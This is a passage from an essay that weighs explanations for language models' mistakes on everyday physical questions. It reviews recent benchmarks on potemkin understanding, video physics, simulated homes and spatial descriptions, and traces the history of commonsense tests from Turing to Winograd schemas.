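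This alone can produce the paradox. Suppose 100 tasks are split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI, so knowing that people find a task easy doesn't help predict how AI will do. But if we remove the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa. A summary by the Berkman Klein Center, also titled *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), calls the paradox "more a statement of AI technologists' values than of fact".

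Narayanan's argument shows that the paradox is untested, but the paradox could still be true, and the essay doesn't test it. The argument does apply well to the anecdotes about errands, because people rarely post a chatbot's correct advice on loading a dishwasher or its failure to predict next year's hit songs.

A fairer comparison uses questions that researchers wrote in one format for every subject, without selecting the ones models got wrong. The test by Ivanova and colleagues comes close. Models fell short by similar amounts on physical and other domains, as the fourth explanation predicts. But they fell further short on spatial relations, and lenient readers can't explain that difference because the scores came from the models' own probabilities.

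### Defining a concept and then misusing it

If readers overlook weaknesses in abstract discussion, making a model apply the concepts it discusses should expose some of those weaknesses. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) did this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models had to define each concept, judge whether examples fitted it, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

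The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models misjudged about 27.5% of examples and had a failure rate of 40% for both writing and editing. Judging examples had the lowest error rate but the highest reported figure, 0.55, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task so that random guessing would score 1.

The study also suggests why readers might be too generous. Exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the error. Mancoridis and colleagues define a "keystone" as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation of the concept.

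A model may have an interpretation that no person would have, agreeing with *f*\* on every question in *S* but answering other questions incorrectly. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A reader who sees a model define justice well may conclude that it understands justice. That inference usually works with people but may not with models.

A second experiment tested whether models contradict themselves. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model with a low rate could still be wrong, because it could misunderstand a concept consistently.

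The comparison with people is the weak point, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. They only give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply. Some of the tasks were also open to dispute, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, and the models tested are well out of date.

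A more recent paper, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), found the same kind of gap with everyday questions about other people's minds. On one test, a Llama model identified people's mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required it to apply this knowledge to their behavior. The gap depends heavily on the test. On a second test, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and in one comparison on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions.

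These failures resemble the ones behind the third explanation, because the model can state something that it then doesn't use. If that happens with abstract concepts as well as with errands, the two explanations are compatible, and people notice the failure more often in errands. But the rhyme example shows that some abstract mistakes are easy to notice too. Anyone can hear that two words don't rhyme, while it may take an economist to spot a misuse of game theory.

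### What models associate with abstract words

Some differences between models and people don't show in any single answer. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. Software sorted the responses into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. For "art", a colorful painting would belong to the first category and a feeling of awe to the second.

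For each word, the researchers calculated the share of a model's responses that fell into each category and compared it with the share for people. If the same words lead people and the model to mention feelings most often, the correlation for that category is close to 1. The table shows the average correlation across categories, except in the last row, where models rated words directly and the average is across 14 scales. The right-hand column gives an estimate of how well two separate groups of people would match.

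| Task | Best model | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List properties of 236 abstract words from another study | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| List properties of 119 concrete words | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 scales | 0.76 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, did best on the first task. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26, so neither size nor general ability helped. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, mentioned feelings less often, and resembled each other more than they resembled people. All 21 models were closer to people on concrete words than on abstract ones, though their reputation might suggest the opposite.

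In the rating task, the models scored how strongly they related a word to things such as color, emotion or morality. The best model came much closer to people here. It is unclear how close, because the main text gives the human figure as 0.89 and an appendix gives 0.78. The lower figure would put the model almost level with people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognize these aspects of meaning when asked about them but don't use them the way people do when answering freely.

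But a low correlation isn't a mistake. A model that responds to "justice" with "law" and "fairness" rather than "anger" hasn't written anything false. The human figures also compare group averages, which smooth out individual quirks, so one person's list would match the group much less well. Chlapanis and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, but that is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. More runs would barely have helped, since going from 10 to 100 with one small model raised the correlation only from 0.309 to 0.322. In the first experiment, the people also responded to German words and the models to English translations, although the second experiment gave much the same result with another set of words.

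The study therefore gives the fourth explanation limited support. Models discuss abstract words differently from people, and a reader is unlikely to notice this in one fluent paragraph. The difference probably makes an account of grief worse if it leaves out how grief feels, but it may not harm an account of a legal theory.

### Right answers with a false step

An expert can check the answer to a physics problem, but a correct answer can come from a bad argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. For each solution, they judged separately whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim.

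Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, which someone who marked only the answers would have missed. A model can reach the right answer despite a mistake if it has memorized the answer, guesses it, or makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

The 16% probably overestimates how often a right answer depended on a faulty argument. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false claim without judging whether the rest of the solution needed it, so some of the 24 solutions may contain only an incidental false remark. The labels are also uncertain. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. The lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions.

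This disagreement is evidence for the fourth explanation. These readers knew the subject and were looking for mistakes, yet they often disagreed about where the first one was. Finding the mistake in the car wash advice takes no training, and once someone points it out, hardly anyone would dispute where it is.

Although lenient readers make abstract work look better than it is, errors in a benchmark can make models score lower than they should. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked questions that a model kept getting wrong. On one set, CMT-Benchmark, they traced 30 of the 32 persistent misses to errors in the benchmark itself. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense.

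One of the model's real errors on CMT-Benchmark resembles the car wash mistake. In all four attempts, it accepted that a system was superconducting and overlooked a special case that the question explicitly allowed. It evidently failed to check a condition, much as other models failed to check where the car was, but only a physicist would notice this error.

A right answer about a physical scene doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) compared models' answers about such scenes with their results on five simpler subtests of the skills involved. Most of the correct answers came when a model had passed only three or four subtests. This alone is weak evidence of shortcuts, since a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each subtest would pass all five only 33% of the time. A stronger sign is that models were hardly more accurate, and sometimes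 less accurate, when they had passed all five. People are therefore likely to miss weak reasoning about physical situations too when the answer is right.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lenient readers can't explain success in computer-checked mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects any invalid step, however elegant the wording. For example, to get from *ab* = *ac* to *b* = *c*, a proof has to establish that *a* is not zero, which an informal argument could easily skip.

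The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed this kind of check. Kelly and colleagues also mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a much smaller job than judging the whole argument. So at least part of the models' success with abstract material is real.

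However, checked proofs do not show how often a model's arguments are correct, because the software discards the failures. Suppose only 5% of a model's attempts at a theorem are valid. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one valid proof in 100 tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Users usually see a model's first attempt at advice about errands. If software could reject every plan that left the car at home, users would see far fewer bad plans from the same model.

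### Where readers are the only check

The fourth explanation applies best to abstract discussion that people can check only by reading it carefully, such as essays, interpretations and arguments about principles. It applies partly to problems with a known answer, because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. It doesn't apply to proofs that a computer has checked.

The lack of a checker may also make models worse at open-ended discussion. Narayanan suggests that it limits their legal reasoning, and Karpathy similarly argued that models improve most where software can check their answers. If so, the lack of a checker both leaves models weaker at open-ended argument and makes that weakness harder to see. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with this idea, because mathematical proofs can be checked.

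The physical mistakes are real even if this explanation is correct. In Opper's repeated test, 33 models never chose "drive", so they got a one-word answer wrong every time, regardless of a reader's impression. But people may be wrong to believe that the same models rarely make comparable mistakes about justice or free will.

None of these studies measured how often readers miss such mistakes. A researcher could do so by planting one mistake in each of several essays about fairness and several sets of instructions for moving furniture, then asking the same people to find them. The share they found would be the detection rate for each subject. Dividing the number of mistakes readers find in models' own writing by that rate would correct for the ones they miss. If readers found 9 mistakes per 100 answers about furniture with a detection rate of 90%, and 2 per 100 essays with a rate of 20%, the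 corrected figure would be 10 per 100 for both.

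## What happens when models get sight, action and time to think

All four explanations can account for a chatbot telling someone to walk to the car wash, but they imply different fixes. The table shows what we should expect from four changes to a model under each explanation. Most of the entries are inferences, because few people who hold these views have said what evidence would count against their view. Han and colleagues are an exception, since they predicted that extra attempts would help less with physical problems than with abstract ones.

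| Explanation | Images and video | Practice at acting | More reasoning effort | Tacit facts stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text leaves out the obvious | Helps with whatever pictures show and people don't write down | Helps if it supplies missing facts | Little help, because the facts are still missing | Large gain |
| Models lack senses and a body | Helps with how things look, less with weight and movement | Largest gain, including on typed questions | Little help | Partial gain, limited to what words can convey |
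| Knowledge goes unused | Little effect on typed questions | Little effect on typed questions | Large gain | Large gain, mainly because the model now attends to the fact |
| Physical mistakes are easier to see | No effect on a gap that strict marking would already remove | The same | Similar gains on physical and abstract questions | Similar gains on both |

Some results don't help us choose between the explanations. For instance, a model that practices driving should get better at driving whichever explanation is right. It is more useful to test whether the practice also improves the model's written advice about driving.

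### Learning from video

Videos show physical facts that people rarely write down, such as that a dropped glass falls. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can tell possible events from impossible ones in 1,416 computer-generated videos. In one set of four videos, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick blocks the path, the ball either changes direction or passes straight through the brick. When the path is clear, it either rolls straight on or swerves for no reason. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed just by learning that swerving looks odd.

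People found this easy. The majority answer from three viewers was right for 96.4% of the videos in the main set, or about 89% for a single viewer if the three made mistakes independently. Guessing would score 50%, and the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. The best model trained to predict video, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, even though Bordes and colleagues counted only each model's best run.

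V-JEPA models learn from video without any words. They see part of a clip and predict the rest, not pixel by pixel but as a list of numbers that summarizes it. The size of the error serves as a measure of surprise:

*S* = *d*(*p*(*c*), *t*)

Here *c* is the part the model has seen, *p*(*c*) is its prediction, *t* is its summary of what happened, and *d* is the distance between the prediction and that summary. If the model has learned how objects behave, its surprise, measured by *d*, should be greater when a ball passes through a brick than when the ball moves in a physically possible way.

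V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test, which had simpler scenes, according to *IntPhys 2*. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that it matched or beat people. On the new test, the same model scored 53.8%. Part of the drop may come from limited memory rather than a poor grasp of physics, because objects stay out of sight for longer in the new videos and the model processes only a short stretch at a time.

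Newer results are only slightly better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 for several video models, depending on the physical principle. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports 57.9% for a large version of V-JEPA 2. Both studies used a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the numbers inside the model, so the low scores mean that the models contained little information about what is physically possible, at least in a form such a classifier could use. *PhysMRV* (2026) reports that general models that accept images also remain well below people on such tests. These results don't cover the strongest general models of late 2026, which may do much better.

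Hristov and colleagues also found that the surprise score doesn't reliably measure surprise about physics. They made videos of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each setting the ball either stopped at that height or kept falling. A real ball would stop on the platform and fall through the gap. But the model's surprise score was higher when the ball stopped in both settings, so it depended on the ball's motion and not on whether anything held the ball up. With a fixed cutoff score for labelling videos impossible, the model was right 80.7% of the time over gaps and 27.1% over solid platforms.

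Training on more video has made little difference. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A larger V-JEPA 2 model, trained on 1.73 million hours of video, scored 52% in the same comparison.

A model can also match people's accuracy without solving the problem the way they do. In a test called Physion, the viewer sees the start of a scene and predicts whether two objects will touch. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 73.2% for V-JEPA 2 and 74.2% for people. The model did 11.8 percentage points better than people on scenes with linked objects but 10.5 points worse on falling dominoes, where each event depends on the one before. Its majority answer differed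 from people's on 26.4% of the scenes, while two halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. If the model's errors were unrelated to people's, the two would have differed on about 39% of scenes at these accuracies, so they did share some of the difficulty. The classifier that turned V-JEPA 2's output into answers had been trained on about 8,000 similar scenes.

### A few millimeters from the edge

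*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on sight because it gave the same images to video generators and to a general model that answers in words. The test contains 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures. One pair shows a box hanging over the edge of a table, slightly short of its tipping point in one picture and slightly past it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it predicts the right outcome for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25%.

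The best of 11 video generators, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 31.3% of the pairs showing real-world scenes, and none of the 11 passed more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. They did worse than chance because they usually produced the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, which guarantees a failure. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that has no body and didn't have to generate a video, passed 87.3% of the same real-world pairs.

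Some of the generators' failures are errors in drawing the outcome rather than predicting it. When Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt, the best generator's average score across real and simulated pairs rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. It could evidently draw many outcomes it hadn't predicted, but it still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong even when given the answer.

The general model's weakness was in reading the picture. In a series of simulated scenes that moved gradually past the tipping point, it was correct 74.2% of the time overall but only 38% of the time right next to that point. When Luo and colleagues let it write software to measure the picture, its accuracy rose above 99%. Adding a physics simulation changed fewer than 1% of its answers. Once the model had measured how far the box extended over the edge, it could easily work out whether the box would fall.

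These results count against the idea that sight is what language models lack. Systems that learned mostly from video did worst, while one that learned from text and pictures did well when it could measure accurately. Xu and colleagues' pilot analysis suggested that pictures bring models' ratings of visual words closer to people's, but rating words is a very different task from predicting which box will fall.

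### Acting in a simulated home

Su and colleagues suspect that models struggle with physical situations because they don't learn by acting. A model watching a video can't push a cup and see what happens, as a child can. *SpatialWorld* tests how well general models act, but not whether practice improves them.

*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 655 physical tasks in simulated homes and streets, such as throwing a rotten lettuce in the trash, and on 105 digital games, such as mazes and Rubik's Cube. At each step, the model received one picture from its own viewpoint and chose an action, such as moving, turning or picking something up. GPT-5 did best on the physical tasks, completing 14.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the games, with 39.0%, and completed 9.2% of the physical tasks.

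One of the games, Snake, gives credit for partial success, which slightly raises the game scores in this comparison. Without it, Gemini's score on the games falls to about 27%, still well above its physical score.

Few of the failures came from not knowing about household objects. The models averaged 50.2% on tasks that only required changing an object, for example by switching it on, but 4.2% on tasks that also required finding their way around, which were longer. Gao and colleagues describe a model that lost track of the obstacles around it on the way to a light switch, and another that acted as if it had already picked up a phone. Higher image resolution made little difference.

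Some failures had more to do with persistence. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5 but completed less than half as many physical tasks, because it tended to stop early. Asked to turn on a laptop and check that it was on, it stopped after 2 steps, while GPT-5 took 18 and succeeded. GPT-5, by contrast, reached the step limit in 63.6% of its failures, so a higher limit might have raised its score. People solved all the tasks while preparing the test, but Gao and colleagues don't report how often people would succeed under the same limits.

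None of the models had any training for these simulators. Sensors and long practice can improve how AI systems handle physical situations, as driverless cars show. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

In the same month, however, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most adults would understand why the patrol cars were there, even if they had never seen a freeway closed that way. This suggests that a system can learn through practice to drive excellently in familiar conditions without understanding unusual ones as well. It is weak evidence, though, because people drive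 into closed roads too, and a few incidents don't show who does it more often.

Waymo's record also can't show whether a system learns anything from driving that it could use in conversation. This is where the explanations make different predictions, and none of these studies tested it.

### Rooms described only in words

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that models still make many of their spatial mistakes when someone describes the room in words instead of showing a picture. If so, the mistakes don't happen only because models lose track of objects when they convert pictures into numbers.

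*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) tested models on 485 questions about written descriptions of real rooms. Some descriptions placed objects by compass direction and others by their position relative to a person or piece of furniture, as in "to the left of the bed". The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 88.7% with compass directions and 58.7% with relative positions. The gap was wider on questions that only asked where things were, with 50 of 56 right for compass directions and 12 of 28 for relative positions.

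If someone lies on their back with their head to the north, their left hand points east. Models often answered west, apparently because west is on the left of a map.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models can't shift from one viewpoint to another. The scores only partly support this, because DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.3% on the questions designed to test such shifts, more than it got on ordinary questions about position. The relative descriptions may also be harder to interpret. "Left of the bed" can mean different sides depending on whether the speaker is lying in it or standing at its foot, and Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept some of the ambiguity of ordinary speech. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from this ambiguity.

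Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, found a steeper drop when they tested models on descriptions of simulated homes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of questions about single objects but only about a quarter of those that required taking a different viewpoint. Accuracy fell sharply on the viewpoint questions for every model except a very small one that did poorly on everything.

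People did no better. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who weren't allowed to take notes. The speakers scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that people and models both fail because holding a described room in memory is hard. They may be right, but people skipped some of these questions and skips counted as wrong, so the zeros may partly reflect people giving up. Either way, the result is poor evidence of a weakness peculiar to AI. The same people could easily find the fridge after turning around in a real kitchen, because they could look for it.

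People may not need to picture a room to reason about the objects in it. Those with aphantasia, who report that they can't form mental images at will, often do about as well as others at mentally rotating objects. In *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, Luo, Gao and Deng (2025) argue that these people still use detailed perceptual information without being aware of it, and that AI systems need something similar. If so, models may fail because they lack perceptual detail, not because they lack conscious pictures. The argument relies mainly on studies of the brain, so it doesn't show that a machine must solve the problem in the same way.

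### Where extra reasoning helps

Extra reasoning has very different effects on different tasks. The table compares the ordinary and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model tested in *SpatialWorld*.

| Tasks | Ordinary version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| All digital games | 5.0% | 28.3% |
| Flat mazes | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Counting blocks in three dimensions | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| All physical tasks | 6.9% | 6.1% |

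This is close to what Han and colleagues predicted, since the gain came on the more abstract tasks. But a maze is also easier to see than a cluttered kitchen, and its whole layout may be in view. In the kitchen, a model that has lost track of where it is can reason at length from a wrong starting point. Performance didn't improve at counting blocks, which suggests that the games' abstract content alone wasn't enough to produce a gain. However, each single-game result comes from only about 20 tasks, and the comparison covers just one pair of models.

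Pan and colleagues gave models typed questions, with prompts that asked either for a direct answer or for reasoning first, and the effect of reasoning depended on the model. On the English viewpoint questions, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by 15.6 percentage points. Some of the losses elsewhere in the test came from formatting rather than spatial errors. When a task required an answer in a strict computer-readable format, models often broke the format by writing out their reasoning. One small model's share of validly formatted answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

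Pan and colleagues asked models to reason but left models trained for long reasoning to future work, and those are the ones most likely to benefit. The viewpoint questions are a fairly good test of whether models fail to use what they know, because the text gives all the positions. DeepSeek's gain shows that it could use much of that information when allowed to work step by step, though it still got more than half the questions wrong.

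In these studies, extra reasoning helped most when the model already had the information it needed. For example, Jo's four-step format corrected most of the car wash answers. Extra reasoning helped much less in *Humanity's First Exam* when a model had misread a picture.

### Which predictions held

The most successful prediction was that extra reasoning would help models answer typed questions. It came from the idea that models have knowledge they don't use. That idea doesn't explain why a model with more reasoning was no better at household tasks, or why viewpoint questions remained hard even when every position was stated.

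Those viewpoint questions are also evidence against the idea that models mainly lack facts that people leave out of text. Supplying the facts wasn't enough, because the model still had to work out how left and right change when someone turns. A defender of the idea could reply that people seldom write down how to do that either. Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely mention positions, which makes this reply plausible for models that learned from pictures.

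Sight helped less than the grounding view would suggest. Supporters of that view can still argue, as Su and colleagues do, that sight has to come with action, and these results don't rule that out. The idea that physical mistakes are merely easier to see fits the results worst on *SpatialWorld*, where software marked every task and extra reasoning produced very unequal gains, though that idea was never meant to explain failures at acting.

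A training experiment could separate the remaining explanations. Researchers would copy one open model several times and give each copy the same amount of extra training. One copy would get text that spells out everyday physical facts. Another would get video from a moving robot with a record of the robot's actions, but no commentary. A third would be trained to spot hidden conditions in contracts and etiquette, with no physical content, and a control copy would get only ordinary text. All the copies would need some ordinary text to keep their language skills from deteriorating.

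The researchers would then ask every copy the same typed questions about errands and equally familiar questions about contracts and inheritances, and mark both by the same strict rules. If missing facts are the problem, the copy trained on physical facts should improve most on errands. If the lack of a body is the problem, the robot's experience should help, especially with questions about turning and reaching. But if the copy that practiced on contracts became much better at errands, that would be strong evidence that it already had the knowledge, because it would have learned no new facts about cars. And if the control copy did equally well on errands and contracts, its typed answers would show no physical gap to explain.

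## Why everyday physical questions have been used to test understanding

Few people can retrain a model to find out why it makes mistakes, so most people have to ask it questions. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about which questions are worth asking since 1950, when Alan Turing started the argument. Turing tried to keep the physical world out of it, but several others chose everyday physical questions, for different reasons.

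### An oral exam on a sonnet

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The typing was meant to separate physical abilities from intellectual ones, so that a machine wouldn't lose for lacking human skin or a person for being slower than an airplane.

Turing used the oral exam to answer Professor Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already test whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion" by asking about what the person has just said.

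In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

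In Turing's sample dialogue about a Shakespeare sonnet, each question depends on the previous answer, so a memorized remark about the poem would not have helped the machine answer the question about Christmas. The topic of the questions matters much less. Turing gave no reason to prefer physical topics, and his other sample questions include an addition problem and a chess problem.

The player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. A wrong sum may therefore help a machine pass for human in the game, although it would be marked as an error in an exam.

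The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004) argues that nothing could do well in an unrestricted conversation unless it could also do many other intelligent things. Dennett thought the test could be short because there are too many possible conversations for anyone to store all the answers, so a system that handles a few well-chosen questions must be working out its answers.

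In one of his questions, Dennett asks for an explanation of a joke. A genie offers an Irishman two wishes. The Irishman asks for a pint of Guinness, sees that the glass refills itself as he drinks, and uses his second wish to ask for another one. The joke depends on the unstated physical fact that nobody needs a second glass if the first never runs out. It also depends on knowing that wishes are precious, so Dennett's reason for using the joke applies to unstated facts of any kind.

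Quick questions worked well against the programs of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that at the end of the twentieth century, questions that weren't very subtle were still enough to easily detect entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's game. Drawing conclusions from good answers is riskier. Dennett assumed that a system able to explain the joke could do much else, which is a fair assumption about people but a less safe one about models, since GPT-5.2 did better than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems but failed Opper's car wash question every time.

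### Grand pianos as wheelbarrows

The psychologist Robert French thought Turing's separation of mind from body could not work. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he proposed asking both players to rate one thing as another on a scale from 0 to 10, such as dry leaves as hiding places, purses as weapons or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. Before the game, the interrogator asks a sample of people the same questions and averages their ratings. The player whose ratings are further from the averages is probably the machine.

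No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in them, but most people will make the connection, and French guessed that they might rate leaves a 4 as a hiding place. He believed that such associations come from a lifetime with human senses and a human body, and that programming them all into a machine would be "virtually impossible". He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees. It would experience cycling, long pants and crowded hallways so differently that enough typed questions would expose it.

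In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied with a simple program that had no body and answered a sample of French's questions using statistics about text. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) responded that knowing which words occur together was not enough, and offered "banana peels as musical instruments" as another item to rate.

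Language models have since learned far more from text than Turney's program could. In a study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 matched people's ratings on most of the sensory scales but on fewer than half of the movement scales. French therefore underestimated what a machine could learn without living a human life, though he may have been partly right about movement.

The more serious objection is that French's questions measure likeness to people rather than understanding. Someone who grew up in a desert might give dry leaves a 0 as hiding places and still know what leaves are. French accepted this objection and made it the main point of his paper. In his parable, the only flying animals on an island are seagulls, so the islanders certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats both fail this test. French concluded that Turing's game has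 the same fault, and a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen*, calls the game too human-centered to be a reasonable test of intelligence in general.

Some of his questions can still be useful if the questioner changes what counts as a good answer. The questioner learns very little from a rating of 1 for grand pianos as wheelbarrows. If the question is instead what someone would have to change about a piano to move gravel with it, the answer can be right or wrong no matter who gives it. A good answer should mention somewhere to put the gravel, and probably the piano's weight.

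### Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted questions that a program could not answer by finding the right text. He asked, for example, whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, a horse race over hedges and ditches. Hardly anyone had written about this, but a person can work out the answer from the height of the hedges and the length of a crocodile's legs.

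Levesque saw that a program could cheat by assuming that anything nobody has mentioned is false. It would correctly answer "no" when asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, without using any facts about legs. But it would also answer "no" for a gazelle, which could probably clear the hedges. A questioner therefore needs to pair an unfamiliar question with a similar one that has the opposite answer.

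Levesque built this requirement into the Winograd schemas, which he proposed in 2011 and named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one or two words changes what a pronoun refers to. In a well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, or because "it" is too small. "It" is the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. The schemas are an early form of the minimal pairs that researchers now use to test models.

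Many Winograd schemas were about physical things, but Winograd's original was about politics. In it, a city council refuses demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Levesque and his colleagues wanted sentences that readers can understand only by using knowledge from outside the text, and knowledge of politics suited that purpose as well as knowledge of physical objects.

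The schemas were hard for programs at first. In a 2016 contest, six programs did no better than guessing, while people got over 90% right, according to Quartz's *Easy questions that computers are terrible at answering*. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had helped to develop the challenge. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), he wrote that, ideally, it would lead researchers to see the limits of learning from large collections of text and return to the basic problems of commonsense reasoning.

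By 2019, language models trained on large collections of text, with some further training on similar problems, were scoring above 90% on these questions. Because each question has two possible answers, a model can score 90% by solving 80% of them and guessing the rest, but this was still a large improvement in three years.

Some of the improvement came from models having seen similar text in training. In 2020, researchers found that many test items overlapped considerably with the leading models' training text, and that the models did significantly worse on items with little overlap. The models hadn't necessarily memorized the answers, and larger models and better training would have raised scores even on unpublished schemas. But once the sentences were public, researchers could no longer tell from a high score how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the text.

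### How to write a question that is too obvious to look up

Davis (2015) also wrote a guide to inventing such questions, *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*. It begins with a question that no program he knew of could answer, "Can you fold a watermelon?" School exams leave out anything everyone knows, because it can't separate good students from bad ones, but Davis thought AI systems often lacked exactly this knowledge. He advised against questions about definitions, such as the name for the movement of soil by wind or water, because a web search finds "erosion" immediately. He also ruled out simple classification and calculations with a standard formula. The table gives some of the kinds of questions he recommended.

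| Kind of question | One of Davis's examples, shortened | Why he expected it to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible or pointless events | Can you put a tomato on top of a watermelon? | Nobody bothers to write that this is possible |
| Time | A farmer with a dozen horses died over 200 years ago. Are any of the horses alive? | The program has to combine how long horses live with the fact that the farmer and the horses were once alive together |
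| Repetition without a fixed end | Tim keeps putting small stones into a pail. What will happen eventually? | Programs reasoned badly about sequences of unknown length |
| Several facts at once | There is a little bleach in the milk. Is it safe to drink if George is careful not to swallow the bleach? | The facts about poisons and about mixed liquids are likely to be in different sources |
| The human body | Can you see your hand if you hold it behind your head? | People have "an unfair advantage" |

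Davis included the tomato question to balance the watermelon question. He noted that if the right answer to every odd question were "impossible", a program or its designer would soon learn the pattern. He also avoided French's problem by testing only valid commonsense reasoning and excluding the errors and illusions common in human thinking.

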